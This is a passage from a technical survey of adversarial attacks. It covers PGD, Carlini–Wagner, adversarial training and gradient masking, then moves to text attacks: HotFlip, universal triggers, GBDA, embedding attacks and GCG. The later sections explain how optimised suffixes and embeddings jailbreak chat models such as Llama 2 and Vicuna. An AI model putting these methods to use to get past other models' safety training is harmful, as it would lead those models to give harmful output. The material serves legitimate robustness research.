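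Dividing by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier total carries over to each step. With $\mu = 0$, this is an ordinary iterative attack. With a larger $\mu$, directions that persist over several steps add up, while directions that keep reversing cancel out. This makes the attack less likely to stop at a poor local maximum. For $T$ steps, Dong and colleagues set $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, so the total change can't exceed the budget.

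They made adversarial examples on Inception v3 and measured how often these also fooled other networks:

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Iterative | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Iterative with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Momentum roughly doubled the rate at which the iterative attack transferred to other networks, without weakening it on the network it was computed for. Dong and colleagues improved transfer further by averaging the scores of several networks and attacking them together. They won both the targeted and the untargeted attack competitions at the 2017 NIPS conference.

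### Projected gradient descent

Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a version of the iterative attack that starts from random points. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random point within the permitted region around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient at that point and move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
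3. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest point in the permitted region.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Start again from other random points, and count the attack as successful if any run changes the label.

Under a max-norm limit, projection clips each pixel's change to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Under a Euclidean limit, projection scales the whole change down to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that, and the steps follow the gradient instead of its sign. In some tests, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of size $2.5\epsilon/100$. A pixel's value can then change by up to $2.5\epsilon$, enough to reach either end of the permitted range, which is $2\epsilon$ wide, from any starting point.

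Restarts help because different starting points can lead to different peaks of the loss. They also require much more computation. With 100 steps and 20 starting points, PGD computes 2,000 gradients per image, compared with one for FGSM.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Like the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues, the attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest change that gives the image a chosen label $t$, but it replaces the cross-entropy loss. In its Euclidean version, the attack minimises

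$$\|r\|_2^2 + c\,f(x + r), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before the softmax. With $\kappa = 0$, the term $f$ is positive until the target class has the highest score and zero afterwards. From then on, the attack only has to make the change smaller. A positive $\kappa$ requires the target class to win by a margin, which gives adversarial examples with higher confidence.

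Using raw scores makes the constant $c$ easier to choose. The probability of the target class is close to zero at the original image, so a loss based on it is almost flat there. The search needs a huge $c$ to get started, but once the probability rises, the same $c$ leaves the size of the change with almost no influence on the search. For one loss of this kind, the attack needed an average $c$ of about a million. Raw scores change more evenly between the original image and the adversarial one. Carlini and Wagner find the smallest workable $c$ by binary search, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each value tried.

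Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks mainly against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network to reproduce the softened output probabilities of a first. It had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but their attacks succeeded on every image.

The loss can also be chosen independently of the attack's aim. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss inside a fixed perturbation budget and found it slightly less effective on their networks than PGD with cross-entropy.

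### PGD as a universal first-order attack

Mądry and colleagues treat attack and defence as two parts of one problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{r \in S} L(\theta, x + r, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the average loss on the attacked images low. If the inner maximum is low enough for an image, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it. But PGD gives only a lower bound on this maximum, so the loss under PGD can be low even when some permitted change would cause a misclassification.

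Adversarial training with PGD approximately solves the whole problem. For each batch of images, it runs the attack and then adjusts the weights using the training gradient at the attacked images. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network, but in practice the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

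Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD searches well enough for this purpose:

1. PGD runs from many random starting points reach different local maxima with almost the same loss.
2. Other attacks that use only the input gradient are therefore unlikely to find a much higher loss.
3. A network that resists PGD should therefore resist all such attacks, which are called first-order because they use first derivatives.

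They present the second step as a conjecture. They also compare their guarantee to modern cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power.

The main evidence for the first step comes from runs with 100,000 random starting points per image, on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses for each image were similar, with no extreme outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the permitted region would be, and the loss dipped along the line between them. The runs had therefore found many separate peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that a much higher isolated peak could still exist, but argue that first-order attacks would rarely find it.

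They then trained networks against PGD and measured their accuracy under several white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 results are for the wider of the two networks they tested.

| Attack | MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, fewest steps tested | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest version tested | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
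| PGD with Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |

Using only FGSM would have overestimated the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points. Restarts also mattered on MNIST, where 40-step attacks from 20 starting points instead of one lowered the accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. Even if the loss peaks for an image have similar heights, a slightly higher one can be enough to change the predicted label.

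For very small networks, one can compute the exact worst case and check how much PGD misses. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, did this for a PGD-trained MNIST network with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Its accuracy was 97.66% under PGD and 96.7% in the exact calculation, so PGD missed adversarial examples for only about 1% of the images. At $\epsilon = 0.3$ the exact calculation took too long to complete.

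### Why training on one-step attacks can fail

PGD training is slow because every weight update requires a multi-step attack. Training on FGSM images would be much faster, but when Mądry and colleagues trained their wide CIFAR-10 network this way, its accuracy was 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD.

The network's accuracy on ordinary images was 90.3%, lower than its accuracy on FGSM images. Kurakin and colleagues had already seen this effect on ImageNet and named it label leaking. Their FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of ordinary images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images with a budget of 8 levels. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and the resulting pattern is simple and predictable. They argued that the network learns to recognise the label from this pattern. In their experiments, label leaking disappeared when the attack did not use the correct label or took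 several steps.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because label leaking also occurred in its experiments when the attack did not use the correct labels. The paper suggests that one-step training reshapes the loss so that a small step along the original gradient lowers it, and the attack then helps the network.

Training on one-step attacks that avoid label leaking still gives little protection against iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained another network on one-step attacks towards the least likely class. It classified about 74% of images correctly under the same attack with budgets from 2 to 16 levels. Under the iterative version with a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training.

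Wong and colleagues found that a small change could make FGSM training work. They started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget, and otherwise trained as before. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$, measured with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts:

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
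| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The FGSM runs took about 12 minutes each and the PGD run took 69 minutes. When FGSM training failed, accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to zero during training, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Stopping just before the drop preserves some robustness.

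*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracks one such collapse on CIFAR-10. For the first 22 or so passes through the training data, the loss was close to linear within the budget, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have seen a sudden improvement. The network had become highly curved around each image, so gradients at nearby points no longer pointed in similar directions and the FGSM step no longer led to a high loss.

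Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by producing more varied training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel change forced to exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, about the same as with ordinary PGD training, so this kind of variety was not essential.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the benefit of the random start to smaller changes. If the random start lowers a pixel by $0.9\epsilon$ and the FGSM step then raises it by $1.25\epsilon$, the pixel ends only $0.35\epsilon$ above its original value. On average, the changes are smaller than with plain FGSM, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. A step of $2\epsilon$ always carries each pixel to the edge of the budget, which removes this benefit and would explain the failure at 16/255. As a check, they ran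 FGSM without a random start but with a step of 7/255. With early stopping, this gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

In their experiments, the random start only raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 the accuracy under PGD was zero. Longer training also brings the problem back. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th but did not prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented it by penalizing differences between gradients at nearby points, which keeps the loss close to linear.

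Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the random start matters because it lets a network recover after a collapse. In its experiments, FGSM training without a random start also kept its robustness if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. In 2024, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* described existing accounts as inadequate.

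### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is a form of gradient masking in which the gradient is a poor guide for FGSM but not for PGD. In other networks, including the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the gradient is a poor guide for PGD too.

Mądry and colleagues had trained the network under a max-norm limit and tested it under a Euclidean limit. PGD found almost no adversarial examples, even with a budget of 4.5. Changes of that size can turn a digit into a different one for a human reader, so a network could hardly be that robust. They then ran the Decision Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's output labels and no gradients. The network proved far more vulnerable than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinarily trained one.

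The likely cause was that the first layer had learned to apply thresholds to pixels. A small change that keeps a pixel below its threshold has no effect on the output, so the pixel's entry in the gradient is zero, even though a larger change that crosses the threshold can have a big effect.

The conjecture covers only attacks that use gradients, so this result doesn't strictly contradict it. But a real attacker can use other methods, which limits the conjecture's value for security. The network's training also covered only the max norm, so the guarantee never included robustness under a Euclidean limit.

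*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that gradient masking was common among published defences. The paper examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were presented as robust to white-box attack without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets set in the original papers. Four of the seven had an accuracy of 0% under these attacks.

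They found three kinds of obfuscated gradient, each with its own remedy:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or incorrect, for example because the defence processes the image with an operation that has no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the output, but substitutes a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. If the processing step barely changes the image, the attacker can simply treat it as if it did nothing.
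- **Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence makes random changes to the image or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence runs the image through many rounds of computation. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables for which the gradient is usable.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy, close to the original figure, at a budget of 0.031. Cascade adversarial training kept 15% at half that budget.

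Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of gradient masking, though they don't expect them to catch every case:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

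PGD's failure on MNIST at a Euclidean budget of 4.5 fits this pattern, but the collapsed FGSM-trained networks do not, because PGD succeeds on them far more often than FGSM does.

### Standard tests and automated attackers

Athalye and colleagues tuned each attack to the defence it faced, which is called an adaptive attack. Such attacks require expert work, and they make it hard to compare defences that different people have tested. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), Croce and Hein therefore proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that a researcher can run without choosing any settings:

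- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and maximises the cross-entropy loss
- the same attack with a loss based on ratios of differences between raw scores, which stays the same if a defence multiplies all its scores by a constant
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and uses no gradients

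Under AutoAttack, an image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. This test is stricter than any single attack because the attacks often succeed on different images. Square Attack also provides a check on gradient masking. When Croce and Hein re-evaluated recent defences with AutoAttack, they found that many reported to improve on PGD training were less robust than claimed. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, only methods that used additional training data did better than PGD training under a max-norm limit.

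AutoAttack remained popular in 2026, when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* used it to test image classifiers. That paper presents AutoAttack as a response to a 2019 checklist, which recommended using varied attacks, checking that each one has run for long enough, and adapting attacks to each defence. AutoAttack does the first two, but it can't replace adaptive attacks because its settings are the same for every defence.

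RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers also invite adaptive attacks and mark entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the CIFAR-10 ranking from about 2024. The leading network, trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, classified 71.07% of images correctly under attack and 93.27% without one. Its accuracy under attack was a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured under PGD in 2017.

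Language models have begun to do some of the expert work of breaking defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on attacking 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from published research code and 24 from teaching exercises with simpler code. An attack counted as successful if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13, but it did best on the research code, where it broke 11 of the 51 defences. These results date from March 2025, and language models have since become much better at programming.

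The agents worked in four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. It then found a useful FGSM step for 13 and extended this to a successful PGD attack for 11. When FGSM worked, PGD usually worked too. In the remaining cases the defence had obfuscated gradients, and Carlini and colleagues report that the model never found the right way around them.

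## Using gradients on text: from pixels to tokens

FGSM and PGD add small amounts to the pixels of an image, and the result is still an image. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because an attacker can only keep a token or replace it with a different one. But a language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers for which gradients exist, and three families of attack use these gradients. Embedding attacks change the numbers directly, without requiring the result to correspond to text. Swap attacks use the gradient to estimate which replacement token would help the attack most. Relaxation attacks let each position hold a blend of tokens during the search and choose a single token afterwards.

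### Why small steps fail

The first layer of a language model is a table with one embedding for each token in its vocabulary. Falcon 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, has a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens. Everything after the table lookup is differentiable, so backpropagation gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each embedding. But an attacker who has to submit text can only use embeddings that are in the table.

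Suppose each token's embedding has two numbers. The prompt contains a token at (1, 0), the only other tokens in the vocabulary are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the gradient at the current token is (0.4, −0.2). The attack is targeted, so the attacker wants to lower the loss. An FGSM step of 0.1 moves the embedding to (0.9, 0.1), where there is no token. Rounding to the nearest token returns it to (1, 0), which undoes the step. PGD gets stuck in the same way if it rounds after every small step. If it rounds only at the end, the final point may be far from every token.

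Trying all possible texts isn't an option either. With a vocabulary of 65,000, there are about $10^{96}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and there are 1.3 million ways to replace even one token in a given sequence.

The perturbation budget doesn't carry over from images to text either. A reader can see any change to a text, and the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect on the meaning. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out that inserting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Typing errors are less likely to change the meaning. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, altered characters in news stories so that a classifier got the topic wrong, and people's median accuracy on the same task fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

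Replacing whole words without changing the meaning is much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a replacement only if both words were the same part of speech and had similar embeddings, and they left common function words alone. With one or two replacements, they fooled a film-review classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had labelled correctly.

Jailbreaks mostly avoid this problem because the attacker writes the prompt and doesn't need it to resemble any other text. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) describes a version of the task in which the attacker may fill one part of the prompt, usually a suffix after the request, with any tokens. The length of the suffix then takes the place of $\epsilon$.

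### Attacks on the embeddings themselves

The simplest solution is to apply the image methods to the embeddings and accept that the result is not text. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this to train better classifiers. They joined the embeddings of a text into one long vector $s$ and moved it by

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_s L(\theta, s, y)}{\|\nabla_s L(\theta, s, y)\|_2}$$

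which is the one-step attack under a Euclidean limit. They also rescaled the embeddings to a standard size, because the network could otherwise learn very large embeddings and make a change of length $\epsilon$ irrelevant.

They intended this as regularisation, not as a defence. The altered embeddings match no word, and a real attacker presumably can't reach that layer of the network. On 25,000 test reviews from the film site IMDB, a variant called virtual adversarial training, which also learns from unlabelled reviews, reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. It looks for the change that moves the model's prediction furthest from its prediction on the original text, so it needs no correct label. Every version of adversarial training did better than every version that used random noise.

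Ebrahimi and colleagues later tested how far such training protects a model against changes to actual text. They trained character-level news classifiers in four ways and attacked each one with HotFlip, their method for swapping characters:

| Training | Error on ordinary text | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
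| With perturbed embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip character swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on perturbed embeddings gave some protection, but much less than training on real swaps. Even the best of these classifiers failed most of the time, partly because the attack used at test time searched more thoroughly than the one used in training.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can feed it any embeddings they like, so the objection that attackers can't reach the embedding layer doesn't apply. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) appended a few embeddings to a harmful instruction and optimised them to produce an affirmative response, with no limit on how far the embeddings could move. They updated all the embeddings at once using the basic iterative method, which steps according to the sign of the gradient. They also tried ordinary gradient descent,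 momentum and two other optimisers, but found signed steps the most stable.

They attacked four open-weight models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and counted an attack as successful if any of its intermediate versions produced a response without a known refusal phrase. The success rate was 100% on every model, except for 99.4% on Vicuna when the attack used only one embedding. Embeddings trained on half of the instructions also worked on nearly all of the other half. Matching refusal phrases is a crude measure because a nonsensical answer counts as a success. However, a separate classifier rated the responses of most models as significantly more toxic under attack.

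Nobody can type these embeddings into a chatbot, so the result doesn't show that any text would have the same effect. The attack searches a much larger set of inputs than a text attack of the same length, since the set includes the embedding of every real token and all the points in between. If a thorough search of that set failed, that would be strong evidence of robustness to text. A successful attack is weaker evidence about text, but it matters directly to anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights. Someone with the weights could also remove the safety training by fine-tuning, but Schwinn and colleagues found that embedding attacks took less computation and succeeded at least as often.

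Embedding attacks can also reveal what information a model still contains. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that had been trained to forget the Harry Potter books, using 55 questions with simple answers. They optimised the attack only to produce an affirmative opening that did not contain the answer, so a correct answer had to come from the model. The attack extracted significantly more correct answers than direct questions. Sampling many ordinary responses was also a strong attack. A question counted as answered if any response was correct, so some of the successes may be lucky guesses.

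Embedding attacks are also attractive for their speed. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) describes them as impractical in the real world but extremely fast, and considers them as a low-compute way to predict how a model would hold up against slower, more realistic attacks. Researchers also use them to generate examples for adversarial training.

### Estimating the effect of a token swap

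HotFlip keeps the input as text and uses the gradient only to choose among replacements. Biggio and colleagues used the same idea in 2013 for inputs that can change only in whole units.

The derivation starts from the one-hot vector $x$ of a token, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, equal to 1 for the token itself and 0 for all others. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ lowers entry $a$ by 1 and raises entry $b$ by 1. To first order, the loss therefore changes by

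$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

The model computes the embedding as $e = \sum_v x_v e_v$, where $e_v$ is the table entry for token $v$. By the chain rule, $\partial L / \partial x_v = e_v \cdot \nabla_e L$, and the estimate becomes

$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_e L$$

Replacing a token changes the loss by approximately the dot product of the change in embedding and the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. An untargeted attack uses the replacement with the largest value, and a targeted attack uses the one with the most negative value.

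In the example above, the current embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.4, −0.2). Moving to (0, 1) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), which scores −0.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. Moving to (−1, 0) changes it by (−2, 0), which scores −0.8. The attack would choose (−1, 0), since its estimated loss is lower.

One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position in the text. A dot product with the gradient at a position then estimates how much swapping the token there would change the loss. Measuring the changes exactly would take a separate forward pass for each possible single-token swap, or 1.3 million passes for a 20-token sequence.

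The estimate is accurate only near the current embedding, but a swap has to jump to another token's embedding. An attacker could take a smaller step on an image, but here the vocabulary fixes the distance. Suppose the true change in loss also includes a curvature term equal to a quarter of the squared length of the jump. The jump to (0, 1) has a squared length of 2, so the loss changes by −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1. The jump to (−1, 0) has the better estimated score, but its squared length is 4, so the loss changes by −0.8 + 1 = +0.2 and the attack gets worse.

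*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a related weakness. The score depends on both the direction and the length of a jump, so a long jump can beat a shorter one that points closer to the direction in which the loss falls fastest. In the example, the jump to (0, 1) is about 18 degrees off that direction and the jump to (−1, 0) about 27 degrees, but the second scores better because it is longer. *TAO-Attack* therefore evaluates direction and length separately.

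The best replacement at one position also depends on the tokens at the others, so Ebrahimi and colleagues made one swap at a time and recomputed the gradient after each. They used beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts (ten in their experiments) and extends the most promising ones.

On AG News, a collection of news stories in four categories, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories while changing at most 10% of the characters. It did so even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong category. When success required only 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

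### Universal triggers and AutoPrompt

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used the same score to find a short sequence of tokens that causes a chosen error on almost any input. They called such a sequence a universal trigger. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a trigger made of one repeated, harmless token and attach it to a batch of texts.
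2. Compute the gradient at each trigger token, averaged over the batch.
3. Score every token in the vocabulary with the first-order estimate and keep the best few candidates for each position.
4. Work through the positions from left to right, measuring the actual loss of the candidates on the batch and keeping the best combinations.
5. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops changing.

The fourth step guards against misleading estimates by using the model's real output to choose among the candidates shortlisted by gradient. Wallace and colleagues also tried PGD on the embeddings, but the swap method converged faster.

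In their first experiment, they attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They excluded words with an obvious emotional meaning, since adding a word of praise to a negative review would be a trivial attack. Adding three words reduced accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a different three reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. For positive reviews, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46% and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

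Triggers also transferred to models that were not used to find them. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Wallace and colleagues used two such models to search for single-word triggers, then tested the words on a third. When the first sentence implied the second, one added word reduced accuracy from about 90% to below 2% on all three models. For contradictions, the best words reduced accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. The triggers matched known biases in the training data, which suggests that the search had found words the models had learned to associate with certain answers.

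They also attacked GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in 2019, and found a trigger that made it produce racist text whatever the user wrote next. They found the trigger using the version with 117 million parameters, but it also worked on the version with 345 million.

In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin and colleagues used the idea for a constructive purpose, searching for prompts that would bring out what the language models BERT and RoBERTa had already learned about tasks such as judging sentiment and recalling facts. The procedure uses gradients to choose replacement tokens for the prompt, measures how likely each one makes the correct answers on a separate batch of examples, and keeps the best token for the next round. Using a separate batch reduces the chance of keeping a token only because it suits a few particular examples. Ben-Tov and Sharif recount in *TROPT* (2026) that small modifications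 to this algorithm later produced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to propose single-token changes and keeps the best one it tests.

### Relaxing the choice of token

Relaxation attacks replace the choice of a single token with a set of weights $\pi$ over the whole vocabulary, which are positive or zero and add up to 1. The model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

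$$e(\pi) = \sum_v \pi_v e_v$$

An attack can use a weighted average of token embeddings in place of a single token's embedding. If all the weight is on one token, the average is that token's ordinary embedding; otherwise it is a blend. The weights can change by small amounts, so gradient descent works, as it does with pixels, but the attack has to return to real tokens at the end.

Rounding to real tokens can lose what the search has gained. Suppose the loss at a point equals its squared distance from (−0.5, 0.5). An equal blend of the tokens at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) lies at that point, so its loss is 0. Rounding to either token raises the loss to 0.5, and no single token is as good as the blend. In a real prompt, this can happen at every position at once, and the model's response to one token depends on all the others.

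Guo and colleagues tried to limit this loss in their Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA). They gave each token at each position an adjustable score $\Theta_v$ and generated weights with the Gumbel-softmax, a formula that imitates random sampling but still has usable derivatives:

$$\pi_v = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_v + g_v)/T\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\Theta_u + g_u)/T\big)}$$

Here $g_v$ is random noise, redrawn each time. The temperature $T$ controls how mixed the weights are. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the model's inputs during the search are close to real text. Guo and colleagues also added penalties for unnatural language and changes in meaning.

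After the search, GBDA draws texts at random from the probabilities it has learned. Some fail to fool the model because the search minimised only an approximation of the real loss, so Guo and colleagues drew up to 100 texts per input and stopped at the first success. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on 1,000 AG News stories from 95.1% to 2.5%, taking about 20 seconds per story. A model may split the finished text into different tokens from those the attack chose. This affected about 2% of tokens, and the reported accuracy includes this effect.

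GBDA did much worse at jailbreaking chat models. A likely reason is that an attack on a topic classifier only has to make one of three wrong labels score above the correct one, while a jailbreak has to make a whole sequence of target tokens probable. Geisler and colleagues also point out that GBDA doesn't force the learned probabilities to settle on one token, even though each sample looks almost like real text.

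Their own attack adapts PGD to language models. Each step moves the weights against the gradient, then applies two projections. The first makes the weights nonnegative and sum to 1 by subtracting the same amount from each and setting negative results to zero. For example, it subtracts 0.1 from (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) to give (0.6, 0.4, 0). Many weights become exactly zero, so the attack soon ignores most of the vocabulary. In one run on Falcon, it narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10.

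The second projection limits how mixed the remaining weights are, measured by $1 - \sum_v \pi_v^2$, which is 0 for a single token and 0.48 for the weights (0.6, 0.4, 0). If this value is too high, the projection moves the weights away from an even blend.

After every step, the attack also picks the token with the largest weight at each position, measures the loss on the resulting text, and keeps the best text so far. This accounts for any harm done by rounding to single tokens, but rounding still slows the search. Geisler and colleagues report that the attack sometimes takes many steps to find a better text, and conclude that real prompts are much harder to find than blended ones.

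They compared three attacks on Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters:

| Attack | Success rate after 60 seconds | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD's speed depends on running many attacks at once. Geisler and colleagues attacked 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time between them, so a prompt attacked alone would not necessarily take 60 seconds. They also tuned their settings on Vicuna with half of the 100 test prompts, and counted an attack as successful if the response contained no refusal phrases. The gap between PGD and GBDA is too large for these choices to explain easily, since the two ran at almost the same speed and both were tuned extensively. Removing the second projection made only a small difference, and Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to how PGD represents the blend.

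### Comparisons at equal compute

Two studies from 2026 compare these families with the same amount of attack compute. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues used AI agents to design new attacks and measured them against 33 published ones. Each attack could choose 15 tokens and had to make a model output 10 random tokens, with a limit of $10^{17}$ arithmetic operations. Random targets test the search itself, because tricks that help only with jailbreaks are useless. These are the average losses over five models, where lower is better:

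| Attack | Family | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Swaps | 4.43 |
| PGD | Relaxation | 4.44 |
| Universal triggers | Swaps | 8.23 |
| AutoPrompt | Swaps | 9.24 |
| GBDA | Relaxation | 11.01 |

Both families include strong and weak attacks, so an attack's details matter more than its family. Tuning also matters. GCG's loss fell to 3.26 after 100 rounds of automatic tuning. The best agent-designed attacks reached a loss of 1.85, and one of them was based on ADC, another relaxation attack.

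Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 attacks for jailbreaking four open-weight models, with 15 harmful instructions and three random starts for each. They ranked the attacks by the lowest loss reached within $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations. Variants of GCG ranked highest, GBDA was near the bottom, and HotFlip came last by a statistically significant margin. This ranking closely matched one based on how harmful the models' responses were. The comparison did not include PGD, but its result for GBDA agrees with that of *Claudini*.

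They also tested how much the gradient contributes. PAL, a variant of GCG, had an average rank of about 3 out of 14. With random numbers in place of the gradient, its average rank was about 5, close to the original GCG's 4.5. The gradient improves the choice of candidates, but without it, an attack that tests enough random swaps on the model can still do nearly as well as GCG.

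## Greedy Coordinate Gradient and its successors

HotFlip chooses token swaps using the gradient's estimate of how each will change the loss. GCG uses this estimate only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model on several hundred of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this search to find suffixes that jailbreak chat models. They acknowledge that each part of the method already existed in similar form and credit its success to the combination.

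### A loss on the opening of the reply

A jailbreak can succeed with many different answers, so the attacker has to decide what the loss should measure. Zou and colleagues chose a short target sentence in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. If the target has tokens $t_1, \dots, t_H$ and $x$ is the whole prompt including the suffix, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log p(t_h \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{h-1})$$

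One forward pass on the prompt followed by the target gives all these probabilities. If a three-token target has a probability of 0.5 at each token, the model produces the whole target 12.5% of the time and the loss is about 2.1.

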